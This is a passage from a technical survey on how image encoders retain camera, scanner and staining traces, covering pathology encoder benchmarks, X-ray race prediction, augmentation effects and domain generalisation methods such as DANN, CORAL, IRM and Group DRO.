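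The table shows a selection of the Camelyon results. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, and guessing gives 50% for both.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Which hospital | PathoROB index | Median margin | Tiles with margin at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% |
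| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 35% |

Hibou-L has the same accuracy on tumours as CONCH, but its margin is far worse, at −0.44. This means that a tile's nearest neighbours with the wrong tissue from the same hospital are only about 39% as far away as its nearest neighbours with the right tissue from the other hospital. The ordinary accuracy test doesn't expose this, because a tile usually has close neighbours that share both its tissue and its hospital. Tiles from a new hospital would have no such neighbours in the stored collection.

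Thirteen of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median margin on Camelyon. On PathoROB's other two main datasets, only one median was negative. But for every encoder on every dataset, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin.

Grisi and colleagues also checked whether the margin predicts mistakes. They trained linear probes to recognise the tissue while increasing the correlation between tissue and centre from V = 0 to V = 1. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on centres from the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. The older index predicted these losses about as well, and the two measures ranked encoders almost identically. The margin is therefore most useful for finding vulnerable tiles within one encoder.

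As with semantic distraction, a margin can be poor because the centre signature is strong or because the content differs little. Of four whole-slide encoders, one had a positive median margin when separating prostate cancer from benign tissue, but all four had negative medians when the labels were six finer grades of disease. The slides also differed between the two tests, so the finer labels may not be the only cause.

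A strong signature doesn't always make diagnosis unreliable. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in staining and scanning. Several, including Virchow and UNI-v2, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the benchmarks, since a signature does the most harm when it correlates with the label.

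### Why pathology encoders retain so much

Most of these pathology encoders are self-supervised, and many use the DINOv2 recipe. Self-supervised photo encoders were among the least sensitive to the camera in the tests by Ramos and colleagues, so the pathology results are surprising.

Part of the contrast comes from differences between the tests. The photo probes classified images by camera maker, with nine options, using only a thin frame around a blank square, whereas the pathology probes use the whole tile and have only a few centres to distinguish. Self-supervised photo encoders also did well when exposure settings changed drastically, as in ImageNet-ES.

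Differences in staining change images by a similarly large amount. Tiles from one of Camelyon's hospitals are visibly more purple than those from the other. DINOv2-B, which was trained on photographs, identified the hospital 91.2% of the time, so an encoder can detect much of the hospital signature without specialising in tissue.

Training on slides seems to strengthen the hospital signal further. All 20 pathology encoders revealed the hospital at least as well as DINOv2-B on Camelyon and on a set of oesophageal tissue, and 17 of them did on the TCGA set. This is probably because tissue tiles resemble one another far more than ordinary photographs do, so stain accounts for a larger share of the differences between training images.

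Augmentation may explain some of the remaining difference, because colour changes designed for photographs may not cover the differences between stains. Developers have begun to adapt these changes. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to existing encoders with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. This suggests that stronger augmentation helps, but doesn't show that weak augmentation caused the problem.

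The way developers sample training images could also matter. When a batch mixes tiles from many centres, the stain helps to tell the tiles apart, so training rewards an encoder for detecting it. The stain would help much less if all the tiles in a batch came from one centre. This remains a hypothesis, because Grisi and colleagues compared finished encoders and did not vary the sampling. The choice of archive can't fully explain the differences between encoders, since Phikon and Midnight-12k both learned only from TCGA, yet their median margins on Camelyon were −0.20 and 0.11.

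Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive to cameras in photographs, but BIFOLD lists them among the most robust in pathology. CONCH, a vision-language encoder for pathology, learned from captioned images in research articles and educational material. If those captions describe the disease and the images come from many laboratories, the stain would be of little use for matching an image to its caption. That would agree with the account by Stojnić and colleagues, but nobody appears to have measured how closely stains and captions correlate in CONCH's training data.

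Large differences in staining, combined with limited variety in content, are the best-supported explanation. Augmentation probably contributes, while the effect of sampling is unknown.

### Matching tiles across scanners and stains

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, a method that tries to remove the signature from encoders that have already been trained. It uses PLISM, a public dataset for which researchers stained neighbouring slices of 46 human tissue types with 13 protocols and scanned each slice on seven scanners. This gives 91 versions of each of 16,278 tissue locations.

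Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 tissue locations.
2. Take a tile from the first combination.
3. Train the encoder to give it an embedding closer to the same location in the second combination than to the other 899 locations there.
4. Repeat for every tile, and in both directions.

All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so the encoder has to use the tissue to find the right answer. SPECTRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, less than 5% of the encoder's size. The team applied it to seven encoders and kept back two scanners and three stains for testing.

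| Measure | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|
| PathoROB index | 0.470–0.861 | 0.836–0.909 |
| Finding the same location, different scanner | 75.2–97.8% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Finding the same location, different stain | 56.0–83.0% | 88.3–93.1% |
| Predicting gene activity (correlation) | 0.375–0.415 | 0.391–0.424 |
| Classifying whole slides, 38 tasks (AUC) | 0.649–0.679 | 0.678–0.698 |

Every encoder improved in every row, although one gain in gene prediction was within the variation between training runs. The gains in the last two rows are small, but they are the best evidence that the encoders still hold useful biological information. The first row somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The location tests used scanner and stain combinations that were absent from training, but the tissue was familiar.

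Other results got worse. Calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, deteriorated for four of the seven encoders. On a set of TCGA tiles, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The encoders may have lost biological information or a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores. On PathoROB's TCGA tiles, which balance cancer types across centres, accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points. This slightly favours the shortcut explanation, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

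PLISM also comes from a single institution. Its slices with different stains don't contain exactly the same cells, so training the encoder to treat them as identical could teach it to ignore small but real differences in tissue. None of the tests measured diagnostic accuracy in patients.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues had already fine-tuned ten encoders with the same aim and reported similar improvements in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). According to the SPECTRA paper, the earlier preprint had not described the training method as of September 2026, so other researchers can't yet tell which differences in training matter.

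### Race recognition from X-rays

A network can also learn to predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do by eye. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. AUC on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and from the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks could still predict race when the researchers used only some parts of the image, or only its coarse or fine detail.

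Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined whether the way hospitals take and process x-rays influences networks' predictions of race. Using two public collections, Lotter varied the range of intensities between black and white and the amount of the body in view, and compared images from different viewing angles. These factors influenced the predictions, partly because the images in the original collections differed between racial groups in the same ways. A calibration step that accounted for such differences, without using the patients' race, reduced diagnostic networks' known tendency to miss disease more often in underserved groups.

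Acquisition settings are therefore one source of the signal, but their influence on the predictions doesn't show how much of the accuracy they explain. It is still unclear how much of the accuracy comes from anatomy, and which image features account for the rest.

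## Random image alterations that hide the camera

Colour tuning, sharpening and compression can all mislead a network when they happen to correlate with particular labels. Developers can weaken that correlation without knowing anything about the cameras by randomly altering the training images, which is called augmentation. If a picture of a mug keeps the label "mug" when it is turned grey, blurred or tinted slightly pink, a network lowers its loss most reliably by using evidence that survives those changes, and camera traces that the changes destroy no longer help much.

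### How random changes produce invariance

Suppose one brand of phone makes every picture 5% brighter than normal and another makes every picture 5% darker. If both brands photograph equally bright scenes, brightness alone reveals the brand every time. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) uses a typical form of colour augmentation, which multiplies brightness by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4. The first brand's pictures then range from 0.63 to 1.47 times normal brightness, and the second brand's from 0.57 to 1.33 times. These ranges overlap so much that the best possible guess based on brightness is right only 58% of the time.

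The same recipe changes the colours of 80% of images and turns 20% grey. If these choices are independent, 16% of training images keep their original colours, and a classifier can still learn from the colour traces in them. A self-supervised encoder compares two altered copies of an image, and both keep their colours in only 2.6% of pairs, so colour traces help it much less.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, explain how training on randomly altered images makes a network invariant to the alterations. A supervised network is trained to give every altered copy of an image the same label, which pulls the copies' embeddings towards one point. Self-supervised methods such as SimSiam compare the copies directly. Under ideal conditions, SimSiam's loss is the variance of the embedding across altered copies.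 If one number in the embedding is 3 for a colour picture of a mug and 1 for the grey copy, its mean is 2 and its variance is 1. The encoder can reduce that variance to zero by no longer responding to colour. MoCo also pushes the embeddings of different images apart, so its encoder can't reach a low loss by giving every image the same embedding.

### What each change does to one photograph

Take a phone photograph of a mug that has some grain, sharpened edges, faint JPEG blocks, its brand's warm colours and slightly dark corners.

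Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cuts independent grain to about 28% of its original strength. It also softens the edges of JPEG blocks and the halos left by sharpening. But it hardly changes an out-of-focus background. If the lens blurred the background by 5 pixels, the added blur increases this to only √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. The mug is still much sharper than the background, so the effect of the aperture is still visible.

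Colour jitter changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole picture. This hides the camera brand's colours, errors in white balance and the effect of exposure on brightness. It does little to patterns within the picture, because every pixel changes by the same rule. If the corners have a brightness of 90 and the centre 100, darkening the picture by 20% gives 72 and 80, so the corners are still 10% darker than the centre. Grain and block edges also stay in place.

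Greyscale removes the camera brand's colours and most of the coloured fringing and JPEG colour smearing. Grain, sharpening and JPEG's effects on brightness remain. None of the three alterations straightens lines bent by the lens.

### Why cropping and flipping are not enough

Most training recipes also crop and flip images. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes a version that mirrors half of the images and takes crops covering between 8% and 100% of the picture. Mirroring doesn't change the amount of grain, and a crop keeps the grain, compression and colour tuning of the full photograph. Enlarging a small crop stretches these patterns, which may disguise their original size but doesn't remove them.

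*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, shows that different crops of an image have such similar colours that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell which image they came from. An encoder can therefore match crops almost perfectly and still learn poor features. The paper recommends combining cropping with colour changes.

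Colour changes aren't enough on their own either. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites SimCLR's results, in which a linear classifier reached 56.3% accuracy with both cropping and colour changes, but only 18.8% with colour changes alone. The paper argues that recolouring can make two pictures of the same kind of thing look more alike, but works best when each crop shows only that thing.

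Camera traces help match crops in the same way, which may be why the encoder that Zheng and colleagues trained on unaltered crops revealed more about lens distortion than MoCo did.

### Retraining CLIP with altered images

Self-supervised encoders differ from CLIP in much more than augmentation, so comparing finished encoders can't show whether augmentation explains their lower sensitivity. To test this, Ramos and colleagues used CLIP's method to train ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, on YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. They compared the default recipe, which has no heavy augmentation, with one that added colour jitter, greyscale and blur in the style of DINOv2. They trained each version from scratch and also from a network already trained on LAION-2B.

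The added changes greatly reduced both the accuracy of probes for processing metadata and the influence of processing on nearest-neighbour classification. Probes for acquisition metadata also became less accurate, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. Ramos and colleagues had reported the same pattern in the conference version, which used the earlier mask.

The design and the training images stayed the same, so this is good evidence that augmentation itself removes traces. It doesn't show which of the three changes mattered most, or explain why SigLIP is less sensitive to JPEG settings.

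The smaller fall for acquisition metadata is consistent with background blur and dark corners surviving all three changes. The test may also understate the effect because, with most of each photograph masked, many acquisition scores start close to chance and have little room to fall.

### Results for a ResNet-50

Stojnić and colleagues tried different combinations of changes on a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels. Their default recipe already included RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations to each image. Removing any of these alterations usually made the network more sensitive to metadata. Adding blur alone clearly reduced sensitivity to processing metadata but had little effect on acquisition metadata. The combination of blur, colour jitter and greyscale reduced both:

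| Measure | Chance | Default recipe | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting JPEG settings | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Predicting resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Predicting camera make | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Predicting aperture | 5.9% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Distraction, JPEG (points) | – | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Distraction, resizing (points) | – | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Distraction, camera type (points) | – | 3.5 | 1.6 |
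| ImageNet accuracy, nearest neighbours | – | 78.2% | 77.3% |

With augmentation, the probes for JPEG settings and resizing lost about a third of their advantage over chance. The probe for camera make lost about a fifth, and the one for aperture about an eighth. Yet distraction fell by roughly half in all three tests. Augmentation seems to have shrunk the traces relative to the content, so they affect the nearest neighbours less, but a probe can still find them. Adding a correction after training lowered JPEG prediction further, to 24.7%.

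Augmentation lowered the probes' accuracy, but the augmented network's early layers still picked up the traces, as they did in the other networks.

The cost was 0.9 points of ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On three harder test sets, accuracy improved:

| Test set | What it contains | Default recipe | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | photographs with added noise, blur and other damage | 44.2% | 45.0% |
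| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white drawings | 26.4% | 30.0% |

Stojnić and colleagues link these gains to the lower sensitivity to metadata. That may be part of the reason, but practice with grey images should help a network recognise black-and-white drawings whether or not it has learned about cameras. The smallest gain was on ImageNet-C, the only one of the three made up of damaged photographs, and its damage includes JPEG compression. If camera traces were the main reason for the gains, the gain there would probably be larger.

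### Simulating a different camera or light

Ordinary colour jitter can turn a banana purple, which no camera is likely to do. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) proposed colour changes that imitate real light. Their method picks a colour temperature between 3,000 K (orange) and 15,000 K (blue), calculates that light's colour, and multiplies the picture's red, green and blue values by it. Under a warm light, for example, a grey pixel of (100, 100, 100) might become (120, 100, 70). The method then adjusts brightness and contrast.

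Zini and colleagues tested the resulting encoder on pictures of birds and vegetables under simulated lights. Its accuracy stayed almost constant between 4,000 K and 14,000 K, while an encoder trained with ordinary jitter did worse as the light moved away from white. Some advantage was expected, because the test used the same kind of change as the training. An error in a camera's white balance looks much like a change of light, so the method should also hide this trace of the camera while keeping objects roughly their natural colors, but it does not hide grain.

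Realistic grain is harder to simulate because it depends on the amount of light. A sensor pixel that collects 100 electrons has random noise of about √100, or 10. With half the light, it collects 50 electrons and has noise of about 7. Halving the original value also gives 50, but it halves the noise to 5, so the simulated dark picture has too little grain. The simulation has to add further noise of 5, because √(5² + 5²) is about 7.

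*Rawgment* (2022) makes this kind of correction. It alters the raw sensor data before the camera's software processes it, and when it adds noise, it accounts for the noise already there. In an object detection test, this method scored 45.3 out of 100, compared with 42.1 for ordinary augmentation combined with an earlier noise method. Without the camera's processing, it scored 32.8, slightly below one of the alternatives. The method was designed for difficult lighting, so these scores measure how well a detector works in darkness and noise, not how much it reveals about the camera.

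Most labelled datasets contain only finished photographs. *ISP4ML* (2019) simulates raw data from them by approximately reversing each processing step, including discarding two thirds of the colour values to recreate the sensor's mosaic. Networks trained this way showed similar trends in accuracy on real raw images. But *Neural Camera Simulators* (2021) reports that guessing the processing steps, especially the tone curve, causes brightness errors, and that a camera's processing also varies with its exposure settings. The simulation also can't recover what JPEG compression rounded away, so some of the original camera's traces will remain beneath those of the simulated one.

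### When colour or detail is part of the answer

Randomly changing an image's colours to hide the camera can also hide the subject's colours. Lee and colleagues trained encoders with different strengths of colour jitter and measured how much colour information their embeddings kept. With stronger jitter, the embeddings kept less, and the encoders identified flowers and food less accurately.

Zini and colleagues found that the size of this drawback varies. The first two columns below show results for a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures of 100 kinds of object, and the other columns show results for a larger network trained on ImageNet.

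| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100, 32 px | Flowers, 32 px | Flowers, 224 px | Birds, 224 px | Textures, 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary jitter and greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 71.4% |
| Simulated light | 47.3% | 42.8% | 90.3% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
| Both encoders joined | 63.5% | 51.7% | 94.0% | 60.7% | 80.5% |

At 32 pixels, training with ordinary jitter made flowers harder to identify than training with no colour changes. At 224 pixels, ordinary jitter did better on flowers than simulated light. Zini and colleagues suggest that larger pictures show enough shape and texture to make colour less important, although the network and its training images also changed between the two sizes. Joining the embeddings of an encoder trained with ordinary jitter and one trained with simulated light gave the best result on every task,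 but it requires training and running two networks. Joining two encoders trained with ordinary jitter gave only 56.2% for birds and 73.5% for textures, so most of the gain on those tasks came from combining different kinds of information.

*Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that developers don't want complete invariance to colour, since they could get that by converting every image to grey. They keep colour because many tasks, such as identifying birds, depend on it. Similarly, telling the time of day depends on brightness. Random changes to colour and brightness are a compromise, which is one reason to expect some camera information to survive them.

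Some methods try to keep the useful information. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) restricts an invariance to part of the network. For rotation, it requires invariance only in the deepest stage, so the earlier stages can still respond to rotation. The paper reports the largest benefits on tasks with fine distinctions, such as identifying flower species. Lee and colleagues added a second training task, in which the network predicts the difference in how two copies of an image were cropped and recoloured. For a SimSiam encoder trained on a small dataset, this raised accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 72.2%, and it also improved recognition of plant diseases from a few examples. But an embedding that reveals how someone recoloured a picture may also reveal how a phone did, so this task could bring back some of the camera traces that augmentation had removed.

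A more selective approach randomises only the features known to be misleading. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied photos from wildlife cameras fixed in one place. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal identifies the camera and doesn't help to recognise species elsewhere. The habitat does help, because African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemalan forests. The team therefore pasted each animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that had also photographed its species. This raised the score on new cameras from the previous best of 33.3% to 36.5%.

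Randomly varying only the colours of the two stains in the Camelyon17 tumour slides raised the score on new hospitals from 75.3% to 90.5%. Changes meant to remove every difference between hospitals can distort the shapes of cells, which help to identify a tumour. Hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, and features associated with later stages are useful for diagnosis.

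Gao and colleagues explain why such changes can help more than extra images from the same sources. Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals. If the hospital with the most advanced cancers also uses the darkest stain, dark stain and advanced cancer will be correlated in the training data, however many slides that hospital supplies. Randomising the stain removes this correlation. For a simplified linear model, the team proved that this reduces both the expected error on new domains and the number of training domains needed. The method depends on someone knowing in advance that the stain is misleading and being able to change it without changing the cells.

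## Training a model to ignore the camera

Gao and colleagues could randomise the stain in tumour slides because they already knew it was misleading. Several other training methods need only a record of which camera took each image. They compare a network's behaviour on images from different cameras and penalise some kind of difference, whichever trace of the camera causes it.

Such records are scarce for web images. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) looked for EXIF data in 13 widely used image collections. Of the 980 million pictures they could download, fewer than 5% had values for shutter speed, aperture and ISO. Researchers have therefore mostly tested these methods on smaller collections from known sources, such as wildlife cameras and hospitals.

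### Learning from several cameras

Developers may have labelled images from several cameras and want a network that works on a new one, from which they have no images, labelled or unlabelled. This problem is called domain generalisation, and here each camera is a domain. The same problem arises when software has to match people across surveillance cameras.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe the network as an encoder followed by a classifier. Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts both to lower the average loss. If each camera supplies the same number of images, that is

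average loss = (loss on camera 1 + … + loss on camera n) ÷ n

A low average loss on the training cameras doesn't guarantee a low loss on a new one. Suppose a phone and a compact camera each supply 1,000 training pictures of mugs and bowls, and mugs make up 90% of the phone's pictures but 10% of the compact camera's. The network can identify the object from its shape 85% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the camera. Guessing the object from the camera trace is right 90% of the time, so the network with the lowest average loss follows the trace whenever the two cues disagree.

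A third camera, a new phone, leaves similar traces in its photos, but its owner photographs mugs and bowls equally often. The network labels every photo a mug, so it is right half the time. A network that used only shape would have been right 85% of the time on all three cameras, but its average loss in training would have been higher.

To do better, a method has to assume that something stays the same from camera to camera, including the new one. Four well-known methods make different assumptions:

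| Method | What training minimises | What it tries to make the same for every camera |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | average label loss − λ × loss of a camera classifier | the whole distribution of embeddings |
| CORAL | average label loss + λ × differences in means and covariances | the means and covariances of the embeddings |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | average label loss + λ × a penalty for cameras that need a different classifier | the best classifier to put on top of the encoder |
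| Group DRO | loss on the worst camera | nothing about the embeddings |

The number λ sets how much the extra term counts.

### Adversarial training against a camera classifier

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the camera from the embedding. This classifier is trained as usual, while the encoder is trained to make the label classifier more accurate and the camera classifier less accurate. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) did both in one pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the camera classifier. The layer passes embeddings forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder.

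The mugs and bowls can show one update. Let t be the camera trace, +1 for the phone and −1 for the compact camera, and let the encoder put w × t into the embedding, with w = 1 at the start. To keep the example small, both classifiers see only this number. The camera classifier gives the correct camera a probability of

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × w))

where v is its own weight. With v = 1, p is 73.1%. The label classifier uses the same formula, also with a weight of 1, so it gives "mug" 73.1% for every phone picture and "bowl" 73.1% for every compact-camera picture. The true share is 90% in both cases. With λ = 1 and a step size of 1, the update works as follows:

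1. The slope of the label loss with respect to w is 0.731 − 0.9 = −0.169. On its own, this would raise w to 1.169, because a stronger trace helps to predict the label.
2. The slope of the camera loss is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. The reversal layer turns it into +0.269.
3. The two add up to +0.1, so w falls from 1 to 0.9.
4. The camera classifier receives its own slope of −0.269 without reversal, so v rises from 1 to 1.269.

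The trace is now 10% weaker, but the camera classifier's accuracy has risen from 73.1% to 75.8% because it has learned to amplify what remains. It would fail completely only at w = 0. This is one way a trace can shrink in an embedding and still be easy for a probe to detect. If λ were below about 0.63, the effect of the labels would dominate and the first step would strengthen the trace.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the goal as a saddle point, where neither the embedding network nor the camera classifier can improve by changing alone. If training succeeds fully, embeddings from every camera have the same distribution, and no camera classifier can do better than chance. The paper is about domain adaptation, in which developers have unlabelled images from the new camera. In domain generalisation they have none, so the camera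 classifier can compare only the training cameras.

Requiring embeddings to have the same distribution for every camera is very restrictive when cameras photograph different things. If 90% of one camera's pictures show mugs and 90% of another's show bowls, embeddings that separate mugs from bowls also reveal a lot about the camera. A variant called C-DANN therefore matches the embeddings across cameras separately for each label, so it compares one camera's mugs only with another camera's mugs.

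### Matching means and covariances

CORAL compares the embeddings from different cameras without a second classifier. For each camera in a training batch, it calculates the mean of every number in the embedding and the covariances, which describe how the numbers vary together. It then adds the squared differences between the cameras' means and covariances to the loss. If one number in the embedding is 1 or 3 equally often for phone pictures, its mean is 2 and its variance is 1. If it is 4 or 8 equally often for compact-camera pictures, its mean is 6 and its variance is 4. The penalty for this number is then (2 − 6)² + (1 − 4)² = 25.

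CORAL targets a weaker kind of invariance than adversarial training does. Suppose the embedding is a single number. For the phone it is always −1 or +1, equally often. For the compact camera it is 0 in three quarters of pictures and −2 or +2 in an eighth each. Both cameras have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the penalty is zero, but the values never overlap and a suitable classifier could identify the camera every time. CORAL is also hard to estimate accurately, because an embedding of 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, which a batch with a few dozen pictures from each camera can estimate only roughly.

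### One best classifier for every camera

IRM allows the embeddings to differ between cameras. It seeks an encoder for which a single linear classifier on the embeddings is the best possible one for each camera separately. In practice, training adds a penalty that measures how steeply each camera's loss would change if the shared classifier's output were scaled up or down. This slope is zero if the classifier is already the best for that camera.

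The penalty can remove a cue, such as a blurred background, when its link to the label differs between cameras. Suppose 80% of the blurred pictures from one camera show birds, but only 60% of those from another. The best classifier for the first camera would give a blurred picture odds of 4 to 1 of showing a bird, while the best for the second would give it odds of 3 to 2. No single classifier is best for both, so the penalty pushes the encoder to drop blur. If the share were 80% for both cameras, the penalty would be zero and the network could keep using blur, even if blur didn't predict birds on the next camera.

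IRM doesn't necessarily remove a trace that identifies the camera, either. In the example with mugs and bowls, a classifier that uses only the trace can give "mug" a probability of 90% for the phone and 10% for the compact camera. Among classifiers that use only the trace, this is the best one for both cameras, so the penalty is zero. IRM would therefore allow the shortcut that fails on the new phone. Images from more cameras could expose the shortcut if cameras with similar traces had different proportions of mugs.

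### Minimising the error on the worst camera

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest loss on any one camera, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. Suppose one network has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on three cameras, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The second is better under Group DRO because its largest loss is 0.6 rather than 0.9, even though its average is higher (0.53 against 0.50).

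During training, the method gives each camera a weight and increases it when that camera's loss is high. A common rule multiplies each weight by e^(step × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start equal and the step is 1, the first network's losses would raise the worst camera's weight from 33% to 48%.

Group DRO minimises the loss on the camera where the network does worst. It doesn't require invariant embeddings, so the network can still recognise every camera and treat each one differently. The average loss on a mixture of pictures from the training cameras can't exceed the worst loss on any one of those cameras. The method therefore offers some protection on a new camera whose pictures resemble such a mixture, but not on one with unfamiliar traces.

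### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare nine methods under equal conditions on seven datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. They trained each network on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested it on the remaining one. Most of the datasets do not use cameras as domains. The domains in PACS, for example, are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

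The exception is Terra Incognita, a set of pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Each domain is a location, and the network has to name the animal. The table shows accuracy on locations that were not in the training images. For each column, the researchers used different images to choose training settings such as λ.

| Method | Familiar locations | One training location held back | The test location itself |
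|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Adversarial training | 48.4% | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

No method is best in all three columns. Choosing the settings on the test location raised the score for ordinary training by 5.5 points, far more than any of the four methods gained over ordinary training in the same column. Developers can't choose settings this way for a camera they have never seen, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included the column only to show how much improvement might be possible. Across all seven datasets, no method beat the average for ordinary training by more than one point, regardless of how the settings were chosen.

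"Ordinary training" in DomainBed already included random colour jitter and occasional greyscale, which hide some camera traces. The comparison shows how little the special objectives added to augmentation, not that a network trained without any precautions would do as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also credit ordinary training's performance to a larger network (ResNet-50) and careful tuning. They note that competing methods might overtake ordinary training with similar improvements, so their result doesn't refute earlier work.

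### Later results on new camera traps

*WILDS* (Koh et al., 2020) collects datasets whose domains arise from real use. In one of them, iWildCam, each camera trap is a domain. The network is scored by macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the network's predictions of that species that are right with the share of that species' animals that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

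| Method | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 |

Koh and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods improved on ordinary training. IRM's score dropped the least from familiar to new cameras, but only because it was already low on familiar ones. The researchers suspect that the usual way of estimating IRM's penalty is unreliable when a camera supplies few images. Group DRO may have a related problem. If the camera the network does worst on takes very dark or blurred pictures, giving it extra weight teaches the network little about the others.

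Newer methods have brought modest gains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on datasets that include Terra Incognita, with settings chosen on familiar locations. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 again scored 47.2%, while LFME, a newer method that learns from a separate expert network for each domain, reached 49.5%. The older methods did much worse than in DomainBed, with 38.1% for adversarial training, 38.7% for IRM and 43.8% for CORAL. Scores for the same method differed by up to ten points between the two tests, which suggests that tuning and implementation still affect these scores more than the choice of objective. On iWildCam, the background swapping by Gao and colleagues reached 36.5, also a larger gain than CORAL's.

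Some recent work reports clearer advantages, though not on cameras. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze the encoder and changed only the training objective for the layers on top. Its method gained 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. Freezing the encoder helps isolate the effect of the objective, but ordinary training then scored only 62.2% on PACS, compared with 85.7% in DomainBed, which trained the whole network. The gains therefore don't show that the new objective would beat well-tuned ordinary training.

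### What changes from one camera trap to the next

Even a large gain on camera traps would be weak evidence that training had removed sensor traces. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists camera angle, lighting, background and vegetation among the differences between iWildCam's cameras. The animals differ too, since a trap by a river photographs different species from one on a dry hillside. Two traps of the same model might have almost identical lenses and sensors, and a network trained on one could still fail on the other because it had learned to associate a particular clearing with deer.

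The success of background swapping suggests that the background accounts for a good part of the problem, but none of the scores above separates its effect from that of optics, noise or compression. The scores also measure only accuracy, not whether adversarial training or CORAL removed information about the camera from the embeddings.

Camelyon17 comes closer to a test of image acquisition. It contains about 450,000 tissue patches of 96 × 96 pixels, each labelled as tumour or normal. Its domains are hospitals, so the background and the species no longer vary, but staining, scanners and patients still do. Gao and colleagues achieved a large gain by randomising only the stain colours, which is good evidence that colour caused many of the errors.

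### Tests that change only the camera settings

ImageNet-ES, the set of pictures photographed from a screen, keeps the subject the same and changes the exposure. Its test set includes photographs taken with 27 manual settings and on automatic. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* reports that a ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original pictures, 50.2% of the photographs taken with manual settings and 32.2% of those taken on automatic.

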